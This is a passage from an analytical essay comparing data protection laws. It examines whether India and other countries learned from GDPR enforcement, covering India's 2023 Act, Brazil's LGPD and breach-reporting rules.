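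A parent must consent for anyone under 18, and companies may not track children or aim advertising at them. Companies the government designates as "significant", because of how much data they hold or how sensitive it is, must appoint a data protection officer based in India and carry out audits and impact assessments.

The Act's highest penalty is 2.5 billion rupees, about $30.5 million. SFLC.in calculated that the maximum for failing to secure data had risen fifty-fold since the 2019 bill, but noted that the 2018 draft tied penalties to worldwide turnover where that gave a higher figure. As in Brazil, a fixed ceiling protects the largest companies most. For a platform with a turnover of $50 billion, a limit of even 1% would be $500 million, more than sixteen times the Act's maximum.

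### What the drafters cited

The Srikrishna committee admired the GDPR. In a passage quoted in *Understanding India's New Data Protection Law* (Burman 2023), the committee placed the EU "at the vanguard of global data protection norms". It added that, according to others, 67 of 120 countries outside Europe had largely adopted the European framework or its predecessor. This is an argument for emulation, because a drafter can learn little about what a law achieved from the number of countries that adopted it.

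The GDPR had applied for only nine weeks when the committee reported, so the committee could hardly have cited results. It could, however, have examined how the 1995 Directive had worked over two decades. In a 2019 review, Burman credited the committee's report with an extensive survey of foreign legal frameworks, but found no estimate of the bill's economic effects and no assessment of the harms Indians were suffering.

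The committee gave domestic reasons for some of its choices. It thought 18 might be too high an age for consent, given how children develop, but recommended it because the Indian Contract Act of 1872 requires people to be 18 to sign a contract. The GDPR sets the age at 16 and lets member states lower it to 13.

In PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary*, the joint committee's reasons come mostly from the bill's wording and the ways people might abuse it. For example, the committee thought that companies might refuse portability to conceal what they were doing, and that the government might misuse its power to exempt agencies. The summary mentions no European case or study, but it is short, and the committee may have discussed some in the full report.

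The ministry's explanatory note to the 2022 draft reportedly lists the laws of Singapore, Australia and the EU among those the ministry reviewed. The draft's wording suggests that Singapore's law mattered most. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, traced "deemed consent", under which the law treats people as having agreed in certain situations, to Singapore's 2012 Act. India's version lacked the protections that Singapore had attached to it, such as the ability to withdraw consent.

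Conventus Law also traced the draft's exclusion of records at least 100 years old to Singapore's Act. In India, a revenue or court record more than a century old may still contain recent entries about living people. A drafter who had thought about how the exclusion would work in India would probably have noticed this. The ministry seems to have replaced one template with another, and may not have studied the results of either.

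Researchers cannot check whether companies sent the ministry evidence from Europe during the 2022 consultation, because the ministry kept the submissions confidential. The official consultation page, MyGov's *Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022* (2022), said this would let people comment freely. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected in *IFF's first read of the draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022* that confidentiality would weaken public trust. The earlier process had been more open, although Access Now's *Assessing India's proposed data protection framework* (2018) criticised the Srikrishna committee for holding only four public consultations in so large a country.

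Ministers spoke mainly about the burden on Indian companies. The day after the withdrawal, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the minister of state for IT, gave an interview to Das Gupta and Lele, published as *'Data protection bill veered away from core issues'* (2022). He blamed the joint committee's many recommendations for making the bill complex and said the bill would have caused "a tremendous amount of compliance challenges for startups", but did not mention the GDPR.

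He did so the following month. According to MediaNama's *'Absolutist' GDPR-like Data Protection Approach Not For India* (2022), Chandrasekhar told The Indian Express that the GDPR was "a little more absolutist" and that India could not have such a law because of its "thriving ecosystem of innovators". This is an opinion about the European law's character and the needs of India's economy, and it would have made as much sense in 2016, before the law took effect.

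Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior IT minister, came closer to citing a result. In Storyboard18's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw on DPDP rules*, he said that India would not replicate the stringent regulations that had stifled innovation in Europe. Some European research supports him, particularly the studies of venture deals and apps, but he named no study. He was speaking sixteen months after Parliament passed the Act, in defence of draft rules to implement it.

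None of these statements mentions a fine, a judgment, a delayed investigation or a measured effect on companies. Parliament had little time to fill this gap in 2023, when the final vote came six days after the bill was introduced. It had examined an earlier bill at length, but the government withdrew that bill.

### Burman's case that the delay helped

Burman makes the fullest argument that India benefited from waiting. He writes that in 2017 and 2018 the GDPR was new and looked like a viable template. By 2022 it had been in effect for four years, and critics had raised "numerous issues with its design and implementation". In his view, the long deliberations let India arrive at a more pragmatic law.

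This is an observer's inference from the order of events. Burman quotes no official who changed a clause because of events in Europe. To show that people had raised problems with the GDPR, he cites five publications: reform proposals by the MEP Axel Voss, an article by the consultancy McKinsey, a report by a Swedish business federation, and papers from two American think tanks. One of the think-tank papers analyses enforcement, and most of the others are about the burden on business. Indian officials could have read all five before the 2022 draft, but we don't know whether any did.

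Burman argued differently in his own articles from 2022. When the government withdrew the 2019 bill, he objected that neither the Srikrishna committee nor the government had analysed its regulatory impact, and that its costs would fall hardest on small firms. In *Resisting the Leviathan* (Burman 2022), he then welcomed the new draft. He pointed out that the GDPR was a modest step for Europe, which already had almost three decades of privacy regulation and case law. In India, a similar law would have given sweeping powers to a regulator with no experience or precedents. This is a good reason to be wary of copying the GDPR, but it does not depend on how the GDPR worked after the EU adopted it.

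Burman's review covered costs, but most of the figures were forecasts. In 2012 the European Commission had predicted that the GDPR would bring an overall benefit, while the UK's Ministry of Justice predicted that its costs to Britain would exceed its benefits. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, estimated that the EU's GDP could fall by 0.8% to 1.3% if foreign companies had to establish businesses in the EU to handle Europeans' data. It also estimated that data localisation could cost India up to 0.8% of GDP. Another study predicted that the number of European companies could fall by 3%. Burman acknowledged that these numbers might not hold for India. When he published the review in May 2019, hardly anyone had measured the GDPR's economic effects.

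The review's most useful point, which does not depend on any of the forecasts, is that India would have borne the costs of a European-style law without one of its main economic benefits. The Commission expected much of the GDPR's economic benefit to come from replacing differing national laws with a single one. India's existing privacy rules were patchy, but they already applied uniformly across the country.

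Burman also gives domestic reasons for the change of course. The Supreme Court had upheld Aadhaar for certain purposes, which settled the dispute that had led the government to promise a law. Years of debate had also produced objections to particular clauses, especially those on localisation. Researchers at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy had argued in October 2018 that the proposed localisation rules had no clear benefit, and by August 2022 the press was reporting that the government would relax them.

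Localisation is probably the clearest case of learning in this history, but the GDPR had little to do with it. The GDPR restricts transfers but does not generally require companies to keep a copy of data in Europe, so India had no European results to study. The Indian government seems to have listened to criticism of its own proposal instead.

European research should have had the most influence on the rules for consent, since studies had shown by early 2020 that a banner's design strongly affects what people accept. A government could have responded by regulating how companies ask for consent, or by relying on consent less. India's Act relies on consent more than the GDPR does, because it has no legitimate interests basis and no separate basis for contracts.

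The 2022 draft also had two problems that Europe had already met. Companies would have had to send new notices to everyone who had already given consent, and Conventus Law warned that this could inundate people with notices, as had happened under the GDPR. The draft required companies to list their purposes, but they could still have asked for a single consent to the whole list. The CNIL had fined Google partly for this practice.

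The treatment of startups fits the European evidence better. The Act lets the government excuse startups and other classes of firms from certain duties, such as giving notice and keeping data accurate, and several European studies had suggested that compliance burdens small firms more. But the ministers' concern for startups would be enough to explain this provision. The choice of duties is also odd because, as Surya objected, customers can hardly give informed consent to a startup that does not have to tell them what it collects.

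### Dropping portability

The joint committee wanted to strengthen people's right to take their data to another company, but the ministry's draft eleven months later left that right out.

Europeans had had the right to data portability for four and a half years when India dropped it, so India could have learned from their experience. The public record contains no reason for this decision, and Chandrasekhar did not mention portability when he explained the withdrawal. Removing the right would have been reasonable if European authorities had found that hardly anyone used it or that it gave away business secrets. Indian ministers and commentators complained instead about costs for small firms, which India could have addressed by requiring portability only from the companies it designates as significant.

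The ministry may have dropped portability simply because it was cutting a bill of 98 sections to about a third of its length, and Burman had listed portability requests among the expenses that many Indian firms might be unable to afford. The government could fairly say that startups will find a shorter law easier to follow. Surya replies that portability gives people control over their data and helps them change providers. Leaving it out probably benefits large companies more than startups, because large companies already hold the records that customers would take elsewhere.

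### A board in place of a regulator

The Data Protection Authority in the earlier drafts would have written regulations and codes of conduct, supervised companies, investigated them and imposed fines. Burman thought it would have had more extensive rule-making powers than its European counterparts. The Data Protection Board in the Act has a much narrower job. It inquires into breaches and complaints, orders companies to remedy breaches, and imposes penalties. It can also settle a case by accepting a company's voluntary undertaking. Companies can appeal to an existing telecoms tribunal.

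The Board cannot make regulations, and it can demand information only during an inquiry. If a health app were secretly selling its users' medical histories, the Authority could have asked for the company's records during routine supervision, but the Board would have to open an inquiry first, so someone outside the company would probably have to notice the sales.

The central government now holds much of the rule-making power that the Authority would have had. It decides how companies give notice, obtain parents' consent and report breaches. It also appoints the Board's members, whose two-year terms are renewable. Surya compared the two-year term with five years at India's competition commission and three at its telecoms regulator, and cited a 2019 judgment in which the Supreme Court found that short, renewable terms increase the government's influence over tribunals. Only one member has to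 be a legal expert, and the chairperson can assign any member to a case. Burman pointed out that the legal member might therefore have no part in a decision to penalise a company.

Before the ministry proposed a Board without the power to write rules in November 2022, it had time to learn from Europe. Ireland's slow investigations were already public knowledge, and they might have made an official doubt that a powerful authority was worth creating. But the Irish parliament's committee had blamed the delays on priorities, procedure and resources. Taking away a regulator's power to write rules does not give it more staff or a timetable, so the Board is a poor remedy for those delays.

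Commentators' public arguments for the Board were about India. Burman thought that having the Board decide one case at a time would allow sensible standards to emerge, whereas an inexperienced authority might write bad rules for the whole economy. He added that Indian governments had gained some expertise by regulating insurance, pensions, telecoms and electricity directly before handing them to independent regulators. On this view, the Board could be a first step towards a proper regulator.

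However, a government that wanted to keep control would have made the same change. The 2022 draft left the Board's composition and the selection and removal of its members entirely to government rules, which simpler regulation did not require. The Act is somewhat better, since it sets qualifications for members and prevents the government from worsening their terms while they serve. It also lets the Board recommend that the government block public access to a company's service after the company has incurred two penalties. No earlier draft included this power, and Burman doubted that it had much to do with privacy.

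### Wider exemptions for the state

The Srikrishna expert committee's 2018 draft exempted security agencies from its rules only where a law authorized the exemption and it was necessary and proportionate. The 2019 bill instead let the government exempt agencies by order. The committee had wanted Parliament to pass a separate law limiting what security agencies could do with data, but no such law exists.

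Of the three changes, the widening of the state's exemptions has the clearest domestic explanation. The biggest step came in December 2019, when the GDPR had been in force for about eighteen months and had produced few results. In 2022 the ministry went further and removed the requirement to specify safeguards. European enforcement could not have justified either step, because the GDPR does not apply to national security and so produces no evidence on whether such exemptions work. Burman, who welcomed most of the Act, describes the state's exemptions as the one part of the government's approach that stayed consistent throughout.

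The Act's exemptions go well beyond secret surveillance. Police can process data without notice or consent to prevent or investigate any offence, and the government can exempt an agency from the whole law in the interests of security or public order. State bodies do not have to delete data once it has served its purpose. If a widow gives her details to get a pension, another department can use them to decide whether she qualifies for a housing subsidy. During the Act's first five years, the government can also exempt any company or class of companies from any provision, for any length of time and without stating its grounds.

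Critics object mainly to the lack of limits on the exemptions. Surya warned that an agency could combine several departments' records into a complete profile of a citizen, and questioned whether this would meet the Supreme Court's requirement that any intrusion on privacy be proportionate. The UK's data protection law has similar exemptions for national security, but a separate British law requires a minister's warrant and a judge's approval before agencies can process personal datasets in bulk. SFLC.in noted that the 2022 draft also favours officials by removing their power under India's freedom of information law to release personal information when the public interest justified it.

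The official case for the exemptions has some merit. The joint committee observed that Indian law already allows reasonable restrictions on personal liberty. It also warned that officials could misuse the power and asked for a fair procedure, which the later texts left out. On benefits, the Srikrishna committee had argued that consent means little when the state is the only provider, because someone who needs a food ration cannot realistically refuse to give her details. That argument supports replacing consent with other safeguards, such as limits on reuse, but the Act relaxes those too. Chandrasekhar maintained in 2022 that the new framework could both make business easier and protect citizens' fundamental rights.

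### India and Brazil

In July 2018 Brazil and India each had a text modelled on the GDPR, before anyone knew how it would work in practice. Brazil enacted its text and amended it later, while India kept redrafting.

By the time India legislated, Brazil had moved closer to the European model by making data protection a constitutional right and its authority independent, while India had moved away from it by giving up an independent regulator and widening the state's exemptions. These were the largest differences between the two laws, and they do not suggest that India used the wait to learn from Europe, because neither matches a fault that Europeans had found in the GDPR. India's relief for small firms does match one, but Brazil's authority had introduced similar relief in January 2022, before India's ministry published its new draft.

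The comparison does not isolate the effect of waiting, because the two countries differed in many other ways. Brazil had been drafting since 2010, and its companies and campaigners needed eight years to reach a compromise. India's committee delivered its draft after about a year. India then spent part of its five-year delay on arguments that Brazil had gone through before 2018. India was the quicker of the two when measured from the start of official drafting.

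Brazil's Congress also had more control over the text than India's Parliament did. It rewrote the government's bill and passed the result. The president vetoed the data protection authority, but he had to accept or reject the other provisions as Congress had written them. In India, the government could withdraw a bill after a parliamentary committee had spent two years on it and replace it with its own. Provisions that limited the government were therefore more likely to survive in Brazil.

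Trade may also have mattered more to Brazil than to India. Both Brazilian rapporteurs argued that a European-style law would attract investment, whereas Indian ministers in 2022 talked about domestic startups. India also had a reason to seek an adequacy decision, because its large outsourcing companies handle European customers' data. But its government weakened both the regulator's independence and the limits on state access, which it would not have done if adequacy had been its priority.

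Brazil's bill moved faster in 2018 amid the Cambridge Analytica scandal and an approaching election. In India, the pressure to pass a law came largely from the Aadhaar case and eased once the Supreme Court had ruled.

Any benefit from India's delay must be weighed against the time people spent without a general data protection law. During the five years of redrafting, Indians continued to rely on the Information Technology Act's narrow right to compensation. The wait continued after the new Act passed in August 2023, because it needed detailed rules that the government did not finalise until 2025.

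## Which provisions later laws copied, changed or dropped

Brazil kept most of the European model, while India discarded much of it. To find out which is more typical, some researchers have measured how much wording data protection laws share, and others have compared the laws provision by provision. They disagree about how much governments learned, partly because they define learning differently.

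### How alike the texts are

McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, a slide presentation, compared the wording of data protection laws by computer. Their method breaks each law into short fragments and looks for fragments that two laws have in common. One of their measures is the Jaccard distance:

1 − (fragments in both texts ÷ different fragments in the two texts together)

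Their other main measure, the cosine distance, also takes account of how often each fragment occurs. It treats the texts as two lists of counts, A and B:

1 − (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

A · B is the sum of the products of the matching counts, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. Both distances are 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with nothing in common.

Suppose one law contains the phrase "notify the authority within 72 hours" and another contains "notify the authority within three days". If each word is a fragment, the phrases share four of their eight distinct words, so the Jaccard distance is 0.5. The cosine distance is 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33. Both distances are quite large for phrases that impose the same deadline. Adding the word "not" to a long clause could reverse its meaning but would hardly change its score.

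To give the numbers some meaning, McNicholas and Crum also measured pairs of texts whose history is known.

| Texts compared | Relationship | Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's Companies Act 1956 and Britain's of 1948 | Known copying | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| Singapore's corporate governance code of 2001 and Britain's of 2000 | Known influence | 0.632 | 0.162 |
| US Copyright Act of 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 | Known influence | 0.768 | 0.420 |
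| US and German tax rules on charities | Unrelated | 0.926 | 0.795 |
| Average pair of data protection laws | To be explained | 0.752 | 0.386 |

By either measure, two data protection laws are on average slightly more similar to each other than the first American copyright statute was to the British one that inspired it. Some of this similarity may come from translation, since a translator who knows the GDPR will probably use its vocabulary.

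The share of near-copies depends heavily on the measure. McNicholas and Crum set the cut-off for similar pairs at 0.69 for Jaccard and 0.2 for cosine, and 14.06% of pairs fall below the Jaccard cut-off but only 1.39% below the cosine one. For the 148 laws in their count of adoptions, that would be about 1,500 pairs by Jaccard and 150 by cosine. They report more near-copies now than at any earlier time. This is partly because every new law adds possible pairs, but they also found that the texts grew more similar over time.

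McNicholas and Crum think laws now cluster by region more than they copy the Directive or the GDPR directly. For example, Antigua and Barbuda and its neighbour Barbados both let organisations use data where necessary to administer justice, which is not among the GDPR's six legal bases. The phrase was in Britain's Data Protection Act 1998, which put the Directive into British law, so the islands probably took it from British law.

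In southern Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe have similar lists of legal bases, but Zimbabwe adds implied consent and leaves out contracts. Zambia requires impact assessments in the situations the GDPR names, while Zimbabwe does not require them. Both countries legislated in 2021, so neither could have learned from how the other's law worked. Drafters who look to a neighbouring country will also find little research. Sharma and colleagues reviewed 21 recent technical studies of privacy, and nearly all considered only European or North American rules.

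McNicholas and Crum conclude that imitation appears to drive many new adoptions more than learning does. They count a country as learning only if it considers a law's costs and its economic, political and privacy effects elsewhere, and as imitating if it copies the law without waiting to see those outcomes. Their evidence is the short time between similar laws. The four most similar pairs of data protection laws were on average 3.5 years apart, compared with more than eight years for gaming compacts (agreements on casinos between American states and Native American tribes) and at least 28 years for bills of rights with a shared legal origin.

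Adoption also seldom paused. Data protection spent seven of its 52 years (13.5%) in what McNicholas and Crum call stasis, compared with 52% for systems that classify hospital patients and 75.7% for gaming compacts.

A gap of 3.5 years is short, given that Twitter's case alone took almost two, so it is reasonable evidence that many drafters did not wait. The lack of pauses is weaker evidence, because so many countries legislate at different speeds that one is nearly always passing a law. India spent five years redrafting its law, but the worldwide series shows no gap because other countries kept passing theirs. Wording close to that of an earlier law doesn't by itself rule out learning either.

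### Why studies of Southeast Asia find more learning

Gomes (2024), in *EU Personal Data Protection Standards Beyond Its Borders*, compared the laws of Laos, Singapore and Thailand with the GDPR and ranked competition and learning above emulation. The trade evidence is persuasive for Laos, whose law is the least like the GDPR of the three. The EU accounted for only 4.3% of Laos's trade in goods in 2017, the year it passed the law. For Singapore, Gomes infers from the volume of trade that companies probably pressed the government to follow Europe, which is plausible, but trade volume is not direct evidence of lobbying.

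Gomes's finding on learning conflicts less with McNicholas and Crum's than it seems to, because they define learning differently. Gomes counts a country as learning when dissatisfaction at home leads it to look abroad for a model. McNicholas and Crum would call that imitation unless its legislators had also looked at the model's results. Zhang and Corning, in *The diffusion of data privacy laws in Southeast Asia*, also use looser definitions than McNicholas and Crum. A country could meet all three without reading any European enforcement decisions.

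According to Gomes, Thai officials worried about data protection partly because the EU had earlier acted against Thailand's fishing and aviation industries. The chairman of Thailand's data protection committee warned that the country could face trade barriers without a law comparable to the GDPR. Thailand's experience had taught officials that falling short of European standards could hurt exporters, but it gave them no evidence about whether the GDPR protects people.

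In 2023, Singapore's regulator judged Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT too harsh and said it preferred a more balanced approach. This reaction to European enforcement came more than two years after Singapore had amended its law.

Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Global norms and regional innovation*, a study of six Southeast Asian countries, argue that states legislating after 2018 had a "temporal advantage" because they could observe how authorities enforced the GDPR. The timing gives this argument little support for Thailand. When its legislature passed the law on 28 February 2019, the only large case had been France's fine against Google five weeks earlier. Indonesia voted in September 2022 and could have observed far more enforcement.

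The clearest example of learning in the study is Vietnam, which revised its own rules after only two years because of how they had worked in practice. In 2023 the government issued a decree on personal data, Decree 13, which drew on the GDPR and other foreign models. It later judged that the decree was not effective enough and that citizens could not exercise their rights in practice. The decree covered only digital data, for instance, and gave people no dedicated procedure for complaints. The 2025 law covers information in any form.

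### What travelled almost intact

Later laws have copied the GDPR's basic terms most widely. Many define personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person, separate the controller from the processor that works for it, and ask for consent that is freely given and informed. Almost all give people the right to see and correct their data, which Latin American constitutions did before the EU. Under the writ of habeas data, which Guatemala put in its constitution in 1985 and Brazil in 1988, people could demand the records that officials kept on them. Families of people whom military regimes had made disappear came to use the writ.

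*Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order*, Boshe and Goberna Caride's study of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, describes Kenya's 2019 Act as closely resembling the GDPR in structure and content. A Kenyan court remarked in 2020 that the Act had adopted the GDPR's definition of personal data. A Nigerian implementing regulation written before the federal Act of 2023 went further, making the GDPR and European judges' interpretation of it persuasive authority where Nigerian rules had no answer. Such a clause lets Nigeria draw on European experience after enactment without redrafting the law.

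Boshe and Goberna Caride also note that the lists of principles in the Algerian, Egyptian and Mauritanian laws omit transparency, and that Ghana's omits integrity and confidentiality. They wonder about the motive, since governments might prefer to leave transparency out. Some of these laws may simply have followed the 1995 Directive, whose list of principles did not name transparency or confidentiality either, although its other articles covered informing people and keeping data secure. Ghana passed its law in 2012, before the GDPR existed, so it cannot have removed anything from it. Nigeria's earlier rules lacked data minimisation and purpose limitation, but the 2023 Act has both.

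Other countries have also copied the GDPR's coverage of foreign companies. Like the GDPR, Thailand's law covers companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in the country or monitor their behaviour. Carrillo and Jackson found similar wording about offering goods and services in the laws of Brazil and Uruguay. Such clauses are easy for a legislature to adopt, but a small country's regulator may have trouble enforcing them against a company with no local office.

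The right to be forgotten, which lets people have outdated search results about them removed, is a principled exception. Carrillo and Jackson describe resistance to it in Latin America, where the regional human rights body's rapporteur on free expression said that people there want to remember. In countries still seeking the truth about past dictatorships, a right to remove information has drawbacks it lacks in most of Europe. Countries could see this without European case statistics, so the change was considered but not based on Europe's results.

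Carrillo and Jackson studied 20 Latin American countries, 12 of which had at least debated new legislation since 2016. Few of the main trading partners of the region's largest economies were European, and most of the countries did not seem to be aiming for adequacy. The reason legislators and commentators most often gave for following Europe was that its standards were the most modern and protective. Because this reason praises the text of the law, it fits emulation better than learning.

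### Consent and the other legal bases

The European studies of cookie banners gave later lawmakers a reason to regulate how websites ask for consent, or to rely on it less.

Singapore's 2020 amendments reduced its reliance on consent by adding an exception for legitimate interests and widening "deemed consent", which India's 2022 draft later imitated. This partly fits the European evidence. But Gomes attributes the change to Singapore's wish to give companies more freedom to use data, and deemed consent gives customers no more control than a badly designed banner.

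China and India, by contrast, rely mainly on consent. China's 2021 law accepts several other grounds, including contracts, legal duties and emergencies, but has no general basis for legitimate interests, so a company whose purpose is not on the list must get consent. India's Act is narrower still. Vietnam's 2023 decree also made consent the main safeguard. If these governments had all been responding to the same European studies, we would expect at least some of them to have relied less on consent.

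Most later laws have the same problem. Thailand, Kenya and Indonesia adopted the European idea of valid consent but did not require websites to make refusing as prominent as accepting, which mattered most in the British experiment. A shopping site in Bangkok can therefore do most of what European sites did after 2018, until the regulator objects.

### Fines, regulators and the state

Few later laws have fully copied the GDPR's fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Thailand caps administrative fines at 5 million baht, about €130,000. Indonesia allows up to 2% of annual revenue. Kenya allows up to 1% of turnover or 5 million shillings (about €35,000), whichever is lower, so the fixed sum caps fines for large companies. Chile's law of December 2024 allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue, but only for larger companies that offend repeatedly. Otherwise the limit is 20,000 of Chile's monthly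 tax units, about €1.3 million.

China and Singapore set higher maximum fines than Europe as a percentage of turnover. China can fine a company up to 5% of its previous year's turnover, and Singapore up to 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore. Singapore tightened its law for domestic reasons, after a 2018 cyberattack exposed the records of 1.5 million patients, including the prime minister's.

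European authorities rarely imposed fines near their maximum, and critics complained about delay, so the lower maximum fines in later laws don't address a problem that Europeans had found. Lower maximums could still be sensible where companies are small.

Later laws often gave regulators less independence than the laws they drew on. Le and colleagues report that Indonesia gave the regulator's role to its communications ministry while a separate agency was pending, and that Vietnam gave it to the Ministry of Public Security. Singapore's and Malaysia's regulators answer to ministries. The Philippines comes closest to the European design. Its commissioners serve fixed terms and are protected against removal, though their office is attached to a government department. Gomes found that Thailand's regulator has no legal or financial guarantee of independence and that its work is divided in a complicated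 way among several committees.

Le and colleagues think ministry-run supervision can work in states with co-ordinated industrial policy, provided that courts and fair procedures limit officials' discretion. Those limits matter a good deal in Vietnam, where the police ministry supervises a law that should also restrain the police. The delays in Ireland did not support the change to ministry-run supervision either, since the Irish parliament had not blamed them on the regulator's independence.

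Kenya's Act gives the Data Commissioner 90 days to investigate and conclude a complaint, whereas the GDPR set no deadline for investigations. This deadline addresses the problem of slow investigations in Ireland, but it may not have been a response to them. Kenya legislated in November 2019, when the Irish delays were only starting to attract criticism. Drafters in any country could have written this clause, yet the EU did not adopt a looser version until 2025.

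Kenya's regulator has also created a framework for settling complaints out of court. Boshe and Goberna Caride connect it to African customs of mediation, which the African Union's data protection treaty, the Malabo Convention, also encourages. Kenya's framework and the EU's new rules on closing complaints early should both reduce backlogs, but only the EU based its rules on experience with a backlog.

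Governments also made exceptions for themselves. Malaysia's law exempts the federal and state governments, and Thailand's gives the government preferential exemptions and lets it extend its powers. In Latin America, the older constitutional right can limit such exceptions. The Dominican Republic's Constitutional Court struck down a law for restricting people's rights over intelligence agencies' databases. As with India's exemptions, European enforcement offered no evidence for or against these choices.

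### Transfers abroad and storage at home

Many countries now allow data to leave only with some protection, though the mechanisms vary. Le and colleagues report that Thailand, much like the EU, combines a government list of approved countries with approved contract clauses. In November 2023 Thailand agreed to accept both the EU's standard clauses and those of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, so exporters do not need to draw up a third set. Singapore accepts a certificate from an Asia-Pacific scheme.

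Malaysia's 2024 amendment dropped the plan for a government list of approved destination countries, which ministers had never put into effect. Companies must now assess the destination country themselves and repeat the assessment at least every three years. European data exporters have had a similar duty since July 2020, when the EU's Court of Justice told users of standard contractual clauses to check whether foreign surveillance law undermines the clauses. Malaysia may have taken the idea from that judgment, or may have given up on a list it could not produce.

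Vietnam is more permissive about sending data abroad. A company can start the transfers and file its assessment within 60 days, without having to show that protection in the other country is equivalent. European companies had complained for years about transfer paperwork, which a rule like Vietnam's would reduce. Le and colleagues attribute the rule to Vietnam's wish to help business and AI development. The drawback is that the data may have been in the wrong hands for two months before an official looks at the assessment.

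Localisation, the requirement to store data within the country, did not come from the GDPR. Indonesia requires government agencies and their partners to process and store data in the country, which also guarantees customers for Indonesian data centres. Boshe and Goberna Caride list localisation duties in Rwanda and Nigeria as well. Vietnam imposed a strict version in its 2018 cybersecurity law and was moving away from it by 2025, after critics said it would hold back the digital economy. Governments have therefore listened to criticism of localisation, but as in India, the criticism was of their own rules.

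### Automated decisions, children and small firms

The GDPR gives people some protection against decisions made purely by computer, such as an automatic refusal of credit. China's law gives people similar rights to an explanation and to refuse such decisions, and it also forbids unreasonable differences in price. The price rule addressed complaints from Chinese consumers that shopping and travel apps charged loyal customers more. China could learn little from Europe on this subject when it voted in 2021, because the EU's Court of Justice did not give its first major ruling on the GDPR's provision, in a case about credit scores, until December 2023.

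Countries mostly take the age at which children can consent to data processing from their own national law. China chose 14, while India and Nigeria chose 18. The EU lets member states choose any age from 13 to 16, and has produced little evidence that any particular age works better. In its largest early case on children, Ireland fined Instagram €405 million in September 2022 over account settings that exposed children's contact details. India's ban on tracking children and targeting advertising at them addresses that sort of harm better than its high age limit does.

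Thailand partly copied the GDPR's relief for small firms. The GDPR excuses organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of their data use, but not if the use is more than occasional, so a bakery with a standing customer list must still keep a record. Thailand's exemption for small organisations has nearly the same exception, and so the same weakness. Vietnam's relief is more generous, letting small companies and startups choose for five years whether to carry out impact assessments and appoint data protection staff.

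The table sets the main choices of Brazil and India beside those of China.

| Provision | GDPR | Brazil | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal bases | Six | Ten, including credit protection | Consent or a closed list of uses | Consent or listed grounds; no legitimate interests |
| Portability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, on conditions the regulator sets |
| Automated decisions | Protection, including human intervention | Review, not necessarily by a person | No specific right | Explanation and refusal; no unfair pricing |
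| Highest fine | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais | 2.5 billion rupees | 5% of turnover or 50 million yuan |
| Parental consent | Under 16, or as low as 13 | Under 12 | Under 18 | Under 14 |
| Regulator | Independent | Independent since 2022 | Board that judges cases; government writes the rules | Office of the state and the Communist Party |
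| Small firms | Limited relief on records | Simplified rules since 2022 | Government can excuse startups from some duties | Regulator to write special rules |

China's column supports Li and Chen, who expected the state's aims to override borrowed provisions where the two conflicted. The three countries differ most from one another on who regulates and on how far companies may use personal data without consent.

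### The duty to report breaches

The duty to report data breaches has spread more widely than most of the GDPR's innovations, and the EU now wants to relax it. Carrillo and Jackson found it in every country they studied closely, though only Uruguay's law and an Argentine bill had copied the GDPR's 72-hour deadline.

Suppose a thief takes the French baker's phone, with her customer list on it, at 6 p.m. on a Friday. Under the GDPR she must tell the data protection authority by 6 p.m. on Monday, unless the theft is unlikely to put customers at risk. If the phone is well encrypted, she only has to note the incident in her own records. She must also tell the customers if the risk to them is high, for instance because the list shows who has coeliac disease. If she doesn't have all the facts by Monday, she can send what she knows and add the rest later.

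The rule sets a lower threshold for telling the authority about a breach than for telling the people affected. By January 2020 the law firm DLA Piper had already counted more than 160,000 breach reports across Europe. Many presumably came from firms that were unsure whether a risk was "unlikely" and reported to be safe.

Brazil had none of this evidence in 2018, and its Congress did not copy the deadline for reporting data breaches. The LGPD asks companies to report them within a "reasonable" time, which the regulator, the ANPD, was to define. It sets the same threshold, "relevant risk or damage", for telling the regulator and the people affected. In 2021 the ANPD advised companies to report within two working days. Its 2022 rules gave small businesses twice as long, and in April 2024 it set a binding limit of three working days.

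A large company in São Paulo that discovers a data theft on Friday evening would have until Wednesday to report it, while a bakery there would normally have until the Monday after that. By 2024, the ANPD could have learned from European reports and from three years of its own, but the regulation is consistent with either, so it doesn't show which the ANPD used.

India's final law requires companies to report more data breaches than its early drafts did. The 2018 expert draft and the government's 2019 bill covered only breaches likely to cause harm, and left the regulator to set the deadline and decide whether to inform the public. In 2021 the joint committee of Parliament added Europe's 72-hour deadline. The ministry's 2022 draft removed it, but by then the harm test was gone too. The 2023 Act requires companies to report every breach to both the Data Protection Board and each person affected.

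The government's rules of November 2025 then brought back the 72 hours. A company must notify its customers and the Board of a breach without delay, and send the Board the details within 72 hours. If the baker in Mumbai e-mails one customer's order to another by mistake, that counts as a breach, and she would have to report it. This is not on the Act's list of duties that the government can excuse startups from.

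India's Act set a lower threshold for reporting data breaches than Europe's, about three and a half years after Europeans knew how many reports a low threshold produces. One argument for the lower threshold is that a company that loses data has an interest in deciding that nobody was harmed. But people who receive a notice about every trivial breach may stop reading them, and a new Board with few staff will have to find the serious cases among the trivial ones.

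The European Commission proposed its own remedy less than a week after India's rules were published. Under the Digital Omnibus, companies would report a breach to the authority only if it was likely to cause a *high* risk, the test that already applies to telling customers, and would have 96 hours to do so. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor supported both changes. The higher threshold addresses the excess of trivial reports. The extra day would not reduce their number, but it would help a firm whose computers are still down. EU lawmakers have not yet agreed on the proposal, so the 72-hour deadline still applies.

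| Rule | Breaches to report to the authority | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | All, unless a risk is unlikely | 72 hours |
| Thailand, 2019 | All, unless a risk is unlikely | 72 hours |
| Nigeria, 2023 | Those likely to cause a risk | 72 hours |
| Kenya, 2019 | Those with a real risk of harm | 72 hours |
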